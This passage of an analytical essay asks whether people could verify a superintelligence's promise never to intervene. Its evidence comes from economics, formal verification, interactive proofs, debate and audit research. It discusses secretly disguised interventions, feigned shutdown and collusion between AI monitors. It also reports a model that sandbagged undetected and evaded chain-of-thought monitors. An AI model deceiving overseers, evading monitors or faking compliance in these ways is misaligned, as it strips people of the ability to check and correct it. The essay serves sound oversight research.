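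Dam and Koetter also found that warnings from supervisors had no effect on moral hazard. Measures aimed directly at a bank's managers, such as dismissing them, reduced it, and penalties did so to a lesser extent. A superintelligence might therefore achieve little by warning people to inspect their dams. It could do more by saving the town and telling everyone which officials had skipped the inspection, so that voters could dismiss them. If the rescue is secret, nobody will know that the dam nearly broke, and the officials who neglected it will keep their jobs and may be promoted for saving money.

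Other studies of banks have found more mixed results. German savings banks lost their government guarantees in 2001 after a lawsuit, and Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, used the change as a natural experiment, with data from 1996 to 2006. A VoxEU column on the research reports that the guarantees were associated with substantial moral hazard. It also explains that creditors may monitor a bank less closely when they expect the government to repay them. Similarly, if people knew about a superintelligence, the journalists and insurers who monitor dam engineers might become less vigilant before the engineers did.

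But *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* found, in a large sample of banks from OECD countries, that guarantees strongly increased the risks taken by the protected banks' competitors. It found no such general effect on the protected banks themselves. If this is right, a protector may make the people it doesn't protect reckless, rather than those it does. For example, a town without protection might cut corners to compete with a protected one.

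The failure of the American bank Lehman Brothers in 2008 shows how hard it is for a rescuer to gain a reputation for firmness. According to *Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, a study covering many countries, letting Lehman fail reduced moral hazard in the short run, but the effect did not last because the damage to the rest of the financial system became apparent. A superintelligence that let one dam break to prove that it meant what it said might have the same problem, since people would be less likely to believe it would let another break if many had drowned the first time.

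A superintelligence would differ from these authorities in ways that could make moral hazard better or worse. Bank owners keep the profits when a gamble succeeds and can leave much of the loss to others when it fails. A town that neglects its dam saves only the price of an inspection, and its people risk their own lives, which should make them more careful than banks. But no government has ever rescued everybody every time, so these studies don't show how people behave when rescue is certain, which is when they have the least reason to be careful.

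### Influence that people know about

Besides rescuing people, which changes what they stand to lose, a hidden protector might steer them in small ways. Its defenders could argue that this influence would stop working if people noticed it. Psychologists and economists have tested that claim with nudges, which change how people choose without forbidding any option or making it much more expensive. A common nudge is a default, the option a person gets if she doesn't pick another.

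In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. Some forms favoured prolonging life by default and others favoured comfort. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards but let them change their answers. The defaults still influenced both groups. In 2016 Mary Steffel and colleagues reported that when companies disclosed the purpose of a default, consumers thought it was fairer, but the default was no less effective. In a 2018 laboratory experiment, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues gave people 10 euros and a default of donating 8 of them to climate protection. The default raised donations, and telling people about its likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly weaken this effect.

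These results undermine the claim that a superintelligence would have to hide to guide people. If it wanted towns to inspect their dams, it could make an annual inspection the default and explain why. Announcing a nudge gives people a chance to object, but it doesn't make them immune, since people who knew about the influence mostly went along with it anyway.

Michelle Wachner and colleagues asked whether a default makes people feel less in charge of their choices. They found no sign that it did, even when they told participants about the default. This is mild evidence against the idea that people must be ignorant of an influence to feel free. But the choices were minor, and the researchers had no further power over the participants. People might feel very differently about a superintelligence that could foresee and arrange most of their lives.

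The experiments also mostly don't address rescue. A default may work because people want to avoid the effort of deciding, or because they take it as advice, and knowing about it gives them little reason to change their minds. But people who know they will reliably be rescued have a good reason to stop paying for inspections.

### Power that someone visibly doesn't use

In a 2006 experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, an "agent" started with 120 points and chose how many to give up for a "principal", who received two points for each one given. Before the agent chose, the principal could require a minimum gift or leave the agent free. When the principal could require at least 10 points, agents gave an average of about 17.5 if the principal did so and about 23 if the principal didn't. Many agents seem to have taken the requirement as a sign of distrust and responded by giving little more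 than they had to.

The agents who gave most knew that the principal could have forced them and had chosen not to. The experiment is therefore closer to declared restraint than to a hidden protector. It could be used to argue for hiding control, since people can't resent a requirement they don't know about, but it also suggests that people sometimes respond well to power that someone openly declines to use.

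The effect may not be large. When Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment, control still discouraged agents, but usually too little to make it ineffective. The principal was also just another participant, whom an agent might want to reward for her trust. It is much less clear whether people would feel insulted by a superintelligence's distrust or flattered by its trust, since they might see its minimum requirements as impersonal, like the weather.

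### The price of deciding for oneself

People may resist handing their decisions to a superintelligence even if they know it would decide well. *Free to Optimize* repeats a claim that animals would rather reward themselves than have a caretaker do it, but Yudkowsky couldn't trace the claim and wasn't sure it was true. There is better evidence about humans.

In 2014 Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured how much money people would give up to keep a decision in their own hands. Each participant could decide about a risky project herself or delegate the decision to somebody else. The researchers found the point at which she was just willing to delegate, then asked her to value the gambles that resulted from deciding and from delegating, without telling her where the gambles came from. If she cared only about the money, she should have valued the two equally. On average, the gamble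 from delegating had to be worth 16.7 per cent more before participants would delegate.

This suggests that people wouldn't hand everything over to somebody only slightly better at it. If a town with the average participant's preferences had a plan for its valley worth 100, it would keep that plan over a machine's plan worth 110 but accept one worth 120. But a superintelligence might offer a plan worth 1,000, and a premium of about a sixth on the town's own plan would then make no difference to the choice.

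Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines an artificial general intelligence that acts in humanity's best interests and makes better decisions than people do. People can follow its recommendations, or insist on deciding for themselves and get worse results. Krook thinks that they will increasingly follow the recommendations, and that institutions will come to favour the machine's decisions until resisting them is difficult. He compares the result to conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for a person who can't look after her own interests. He thinks people would then lose skills such as critical thinking and even caring for one another. He regards the loss of autonomy as a harm that no reward can make up for.

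Krook's argument is conceptual, and he has no data on people who live with such a machine. The experiment by Bartling and colleagues can't refute him, because its participants were deciding about small sums with another person. They might demand far more to give up their country's independence than to give up one decision in a laboratory, or they might get used to giving up small decisions until they had few left.

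If Krook is right, people have a reason to fear a known superintelligence even if they never expect it to rescue them. But his scenario requires it to make decisions for everyone who asks. A known superintelligence could refuse to choose people's jobs, partners or governments. Even a very kind one could keep refusing to say whom to vote for, though it could not keep refusing to save a town from a flood.

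## Whether humans could verify a declared policy of non-intervention

Suppose a superintelligence announces that it will never touch a dam, and fifty years later engineers can explain why every dam in the country has stood or fallen. People would see the same thing whether the superintelligence had kept its word or had secretly strengthened a thousand dams and disguised every repair perfectly. These two theories are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict exactly the same observations, so no observation can decide between them.

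If somebody catches the machine strengthening a dam, the declaration was false. But no number of uneventful years can prove that it was true.

### What a clean record shows

Real disguises may be imperfect, so a clean record can still count for something. Let n be the number of secret corrections and p the chance that people notice any one of them. If the chances are independent, all the corrections escape notice with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An honest machine always leaves a clean record, because it has made no corrections. Suppose people start at even odds between an honest machine and one that makes n corrections. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability of secret corrections after a clean record is

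(1 − p)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − p)ⁿ).

For 1,000 corrections, the results are:

| Chance of noticing each correction | Chance that all 1,000 escape notice | Suspicion after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 27% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 47.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | just under 50% |

In the last row, people have learned almost nothing from fifty years of watching. To bring their suspicion down to 1 per cent, they would have to watch long enough for a dishonest machine to have made about 4.6 million corrections, and detect none.

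The machine also has some control over both numbers, because it can improve its disguises or act less often. If it makes only ten corrections, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery, a clean record still leaves suspicion at almost 50 per cent. People therefore learn least about rare interventions, even though a single one could decide an election.

Even a breach of the policy may be hard to recognise. Dams sometimes survive floods that should have destroyed them, and the reason may just be luck. Suppose luck alone has a 20 per cent chance of producing at least one suspicious case. If the machine also makes 1,000 corrections, and people have a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing each, the chance of at least one suspicious case from either source rises to 71 per cent. For someone who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that the machine was intervening, finding such a case would raise that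 probability to about 78 per cent, and the machine could still deny it.

People wouldn't have to catch individual repairs if they knew how many dams should fail without them. They could compare the failures with records from before the machine existed, but engineers would have learned a lot since then, some of it perhaps from the machine's public advice, so better engineering could explain a drop in failures. People could also crush rock samples in a laboratory and calculate how many dams should have broken, but a machine that could strengthen bedrock without leaving a trace could presumably strengthen the samples too.

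### Reading the program

People could inspect the machine instead of its record. However, no test can determine, for every program, whether a machine running it will ever intervene. This follows from Rice's theorem (1953), under which no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* why no test can correctly predict what every program will do. If inspectors had such a test, somebody could write a program that ran the test on its own code and then did the opposite of what the test predicted, so the test would be wrong about that program.

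The theorem is about arbitrary programs, though, and people don't have to accept an arbitrary superintelligence. Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems only from components with proven properties, joined in ways that preserve those properties. One design has a filter that checks each output and replaces any unacceptable one with something harmless. The filter can't check an output that never arrives, so they want systems that always finish their calculations. For the dams, the filter would have to detect every order that amounted to an intervention, and somebody would have to define what counts as an intervention.

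An inspector could in principle check a system of this kind completely if its inputs have a fixed size. But an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values. For 100 bits, about a dozen letters of text, checking a billion inputs a second would take 40 trillion years.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses a different formalism and concludes that, even for arbitrary machines, Rice's theorem can't in general be used to determine whether traits such as being moral or contained are decidable. If Fox is right, the theorem doesn't prove that verification is impossible, though this result doesn't provide a method for it.

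A superintelligence would probably also keep rewriting itself. In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no algorithm can tell, for systems in general, whether a system certified as safe today will still deserve the certificate after it next changes its own code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that inspectors can sometimes verify one fixed machine at one moment, but objects to Melo and colleagues that this doesn't cover whatever the machine turns into. This result, too, is about systems in general, so a particular machine that wanted people to trust it could agree to make only changes that came with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such arrangements as sacrifices, because the system gives up some generality or the verifier gives up some speed or certainty, but a machine that meant to leave people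 alone might not mind.

### A weak examiner and a powerful witness

People may be able to check what a superintelligence tells them without understanding how it thinks. In an interactive proof, which computer scientists introduced in 1985, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions, often chosen at random, and decides whether to accept. A good scheme is complete, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and sound, meaning no prover, however clever, can convince the verifier of a false one except with a small probability.

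Freivalds' check is a simple case. A prover claims that multiplying two square tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. If each table has 1,000 rows and columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications. The verifier picks a random column x of zeros and ones and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time. After twenty rounds, a false claim has less than one chance in a million of passing.

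*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the idea to people who question a large language model (LLM). Classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, but people do, so the paper includes the chance that a person gets a check wrong. Each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim, but it also adds a chance that they will reject a true one because they are tired or confused. In one example, with assumed figures for mental effort, five small random checks meet the targets for both kinds of error, while one large check with the same total effort doesn't.

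Another of their examples is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule contains a conflict. If the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks one, a random check finds the conflict with probability 1 in 100. If the organiser drew from the full list every time, they would need 459 checks to be 99 per cent sure of finding it, so checking all 100 requirements would be quicker. Random checks are efficient only when a false claim causes errors in many places. Interactive proofs ensure that a false mathematical statement does this, but nothing ensures that a false claim about dams would.

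Classical interactive proofs also need a precisely defined computation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, extend them to computations that consult an "oracle", a black box such as human judgement or the web. No efficient scheme works for all such computations, because the result may depend on every oracle answer, and the verifier would then have to check them all. Chen and colleagues show that efficient schemes are possible for "robust" computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the answers change.

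A single intervention would make the claim "The machine has never intervened" false. "The machine has strengthened fewer than one dam in a hundred" can remain true despite some interventions, and inspectors could test it by sampling. If the machine had strengthened at least 1 per cent of dams, a random sample of 459 would include a strengthened one with a probability of at least 99 per cent. But the sample is useful only if inspectors can recognise a strengthened dam, and a good disguise prevents that.

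A superintelligence could use an interactive proof to convince people of a theorem about stress in rock, but a claim about what it did in a particular valley on a given day isn't a theorem. It could perhaps prove that a log of its actions contains no order to interfere with a dam, but people would need some other way to know that the log was complete. Even for ordinary AI systems, *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) acknowledges a gap between the theory and the methods it has inspired.

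### Proofs about the physical world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of powerful AI to supply mathematical guarantees about what it does in the world. Their approach has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

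Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. People can understand that program, and they wouldn't need to understand the AI or even the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't provide this assurance, because testers may miss a serious fault and a deceptive system may behave well only during tests. They compare AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but after engineers developed better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade.

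A guarantee of non-intervention would need a specification that defines intervention. The specification could compare what happens with what would have happened if the machine had done nothing. But a machine that answers a farmer's question changes what grows in his field, so the specification would have to permit some differences. The world model would also have to cover human behaviour, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of people can be both understandable and very accurate. They suggest that it could allow for a range of possible behaviour, with a proof that holds for the whole range. A machine that spoke at all might fail such a test, because the range could include someone acting on whatever it said.

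Small errors in the model also compound. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 per day, this minimum falls to about 33 per cent after thirty years, but if ε is one in a million, it is still about 99 per cent.

The forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof covered bugs in the code, but not a faulty transistor or the landing itself. According to an analysis cited in the post, software accounts for only about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions. The post adds that a leading simulation in 2022 covered twenty minutes in the life of one very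 simple cell, so a proof that depended on modelling human bodies or minds is a long way off.

A commenter on the post argues that this criticism is partly unfair, because Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the speaker likes the idea of using AI to write formally verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. The narrower guarantees do seem more realistic, but "never changes the course of human affairs" is about the broadest specification anyone could write.

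A superintelligence might build a far better world model than human scientists can. People would then have to decide whether to trust a model supplied by the machine they were trying to check.

Dalrymple worked on these ideas as director of the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the programme dropped its plan to fund a team developing specialised AI because he expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. He hoped to demonstrate the programme's tools on a formally verified firewall. His successor, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that timely international agreement to run powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper" had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first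 application. A verified firewall would be valuable, but it is much easier to specify than a superintelligence that leaves people alone.

Ammann adds that as AI systems do more of the proving, people's trust has to rest on the specifications and assumptions, so they must examine these carefully. People also need good reason to think that a proof concerns the system in front of them, because a superintelligence that wanted to cheat could supply a valid proof about a different machine.

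### Other machines as witnesses

People who can't notice a disguised correction might ask a second superintelligence to watch for one. If it noticed one correction in ten, the chance of it missing all 1,000 out of 1,000 would be negligible. If it reported none, that would then be very strong evidence of non-intervention, provided that it wasn't hiding any it had seen.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the second machine would keep quiet about the first one's corrections. It will certainly report nothing if the first machine is honest, and there is about a 30 per cent chance that it will report nothing if the first machine has made 1,000 corrections. Starting again from even odds, people who hear nothing should put the probability that the first machine has been intervening at about 23 per cent. Making the second machine better at detecting corrections can't reduce this any further,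 because the remaining doubt is about whether it would report them.

A second benevolent superintelligence might not reveal that the first had breached its policy. If the first has concluded that people are better off not knowing, an equally kind and intelligent second one may well agree. A hostile rival would have more reason to expose a breach, but also to invent one, so people would need evidence from the rival that they could check themselves.

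AI researchers have studied a related arrangement called debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. As Chen and colleagues point out, debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. The second assumption depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which may not always be true. A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that its flaw is very hard to find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial remedy. One system breaks the problem into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. An honest estimator can still win against an incorrect argument, but the method is useful only under an extra assumption about the arguments' stability.

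Honesty may not be enough to verify the policy either. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that systems that behave honestly and stick to their task may still pursue hidden objectives, for example by disclosing information they shouldn't. Two superintelligences could answer truthfully about every dam and still cooperate on something nobody had asked about.

Using more machines to audit the first doesn't solve the verification problem. Gumbau Mezquita argues that any system able to audit a general AI must be a general AI too, so it also needs an auditor, and so on without end. Human institutions face the same regress and manage it by having courts, newspapers and voters watch one another. This works because none is vastly better than the others at concealment. A similar balance among superintelligences would help people only if at least one of them had a lasting reason to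 tell people the truth.

### How well auditors can check today's AI

Researchers already try to find out whether AI systems do what they appear to do. In March 2025, Anthropic reported an audit game in which auditors looked for an objective hidden in a model. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published work on covert actions by AI models and on whether models realise they are being tested. The organisers of an audit game can check the auditors' findings because they know the hidden objective, but nobody outside a superintelligence would know its actual policy and be able to compare it with the declared one.

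OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, reports that the model behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. But it is also harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works towards an answer. Astra has more control over this reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform without being noticed, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks.

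If a monitor becomes less effective, it raises fewer flags even when behaviour stays the same. For example, a monitor that catches 80 per cent of 100 violations would raise 80 flags, while one that catches 40 per cent would raise 40. Astra's improvement may still be real. OpenAI found better behaviour in several other evaluations, and most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade. It also found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. But OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on reading the chain of thought.

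A model's reasoning may become even harder to read. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitoring.

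AI can help with some of the checking. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another. In two stress tests, the questioner rejected most of the wrong answers that the other model had been told to defend. In other runs, the answers that survived questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No humans took part, so the results don't show how well a person would have done.

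Testing non-intervention has a further difficulty that better monitoring wouldn't solve. Suppose auditors build a dam on bad rock in an empty valley and wait to see whether the superintelligence lets it break. If it recognises the test, it may behave differently from usual. Even if it doesn't try to deceive anyone, it has no reason to save a dam with nobody below it. A superintelligence that would intervene to save a town, despite its promise, could therefore pass this test honestly every time, and the auditors would have to put a town in danger to find out.

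### Giving up the power to intervene

A benevolent superintelligence that promised never to intervene could still break its promise. If it gave up the power to intervene, people would no longer have to wonder whether the promise was sincere. They could check what the superintelligence was able to do instead of trying to find out everything it had done.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe modest steps in this direction, including hardware that provably works only in one geographic area, stops working after a set time ("mortal" hardware), or has a remote off switch. They intend these features for near-term AI hardware, and nobody has shown that they would constrain a superintelligence. Still, a machine that ran only on mortal hardware would stop unless people renewed it, so besides promising not to intervene, it would have to let people decide whether it kept running.

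An off switch would also allow a better test than searching for repaired dams. Suppose no dam has broken for decades, then people turn the machine off for a year and five break. They would have good reason to think it had been preventing failures. If five a year had been breaking all along and the rate stayed the same, they would have somewhat less reason to suspect it. One year would usually be long enough, because if dams fail independently at a true rate of five a year, the probability of a year with no failures is only 0.7 per cent.

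If the machine had been saving people, some would die during the year the experiment kept it off. The experiment also works badly for rare events. If the machine prevented one war a century, a year without it would probably look normal. And a machine that expected the experiment could strengthen every weak dam beforehand, so that its help would still prevent dam failures while it was off.

Surrendering power also brings back the problem of verification, because humans cannot distinguish a real surrender from a successful pretence. A superintelligence that shuts itself down in public may be running somewhere else. The best time to install limits is therefore before anyone switches the machine on, when it cannot interfere with people inspecting the hardware. This resembles Melo and colleagues' advice to build a provable system from the start, and it has the same weakness, because the inspectors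 may overlook something that the machine later finds.

A benevolent machine might refuse to give up all its power, and people might want it to keep some. A machine that can't strengthen a dam or change a vote may not be able to deflect an asteroid either. It could instead give up the ability to act in secret. For example, people could confine it to equipment they own that records every order and has sensors designed to reveal tampering. It could still deflect the asteroid, but everybody would know. It could also still influence people through what it says, which is the hardest power to remove from a machine that people want to consult. But people could at least record what it tells each of them and compare the answers.

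### What an unproved promise is worth

People often act sensibly on promises they can't verify. In the earlier example, a town with a £10 million dam should pay £2 million for an inspection if it thinks the chance of a secret rescue is below one half. Suppose the town thinks there is a 27 per cent chance that the machine makes corrections at all. The chance of a rescue can't be higher than that, so the town should inspect even if it isn't sure that the machine is honest. At a 27 per cent chance of rescue, inspecting costs at most £2.73 million on average, compared with £3.65 million for not inspecting.

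A declaration also puts the machine's credibility at risk. If people notice that it has strengthened a dam after promising not to, they learn that it lies, not just that it helps with dams, and they have reason to doubt everything else it has told them. A machine planning 1,000 corrections, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery, has a 63 per cent chance of being caught at least once. If it needs people's trust, for instance so that they will believe its warnings about earthquakes, this is a strong reason to keep its word. If the chance of discovery is one in a million each time, the chance of being caught at least once is only 0.1 per cent, and its reason to keep its word has to come from its own honesty.

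Some promises are much easier to check than others. If the machine promises to truthfully answer a town's questions about the rock beneath it, the town can drill to check the answers. It can choose the questions at random and include some that it has already answered for itself. A promise to prevent any accident that would kill more than a thousand people is harder to confirm, but one such accident would show that the machine had broken it. A promise never to act in secret leaves people the least evidence to check. The machine could build a reputation by keeping the promises that people can check, but a clever machine that intended to deceive them would do the same.

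If the machine is honest, people who believe its declaration can plan and make laws on a correct assumption. By Nozick's standard, though, they don't know the declaration is true, because they would believe it just as firmly if the machine were lying well. They also can't settle their doubts by challenging the declaration, since the machine controls much of the evidence they would need.

A town that has built a good dam under an honest machine may therefore still wonder whether the dam is its own work. But it can be much less doubtful about its own dam than about whether the machine has intervened at all. Suppose the country has 100,000 dams, and people think it equally likely that the machine has strengthened none of them or 1,000. If they have no reason to think it strengthened one dam rather than another, the chance that it strengthened a particular dam is 0.5 per cent. A town whose dam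 has just survived the worst flood in its history should put the figure higher, and it would be wise to drill into the rock before building another.
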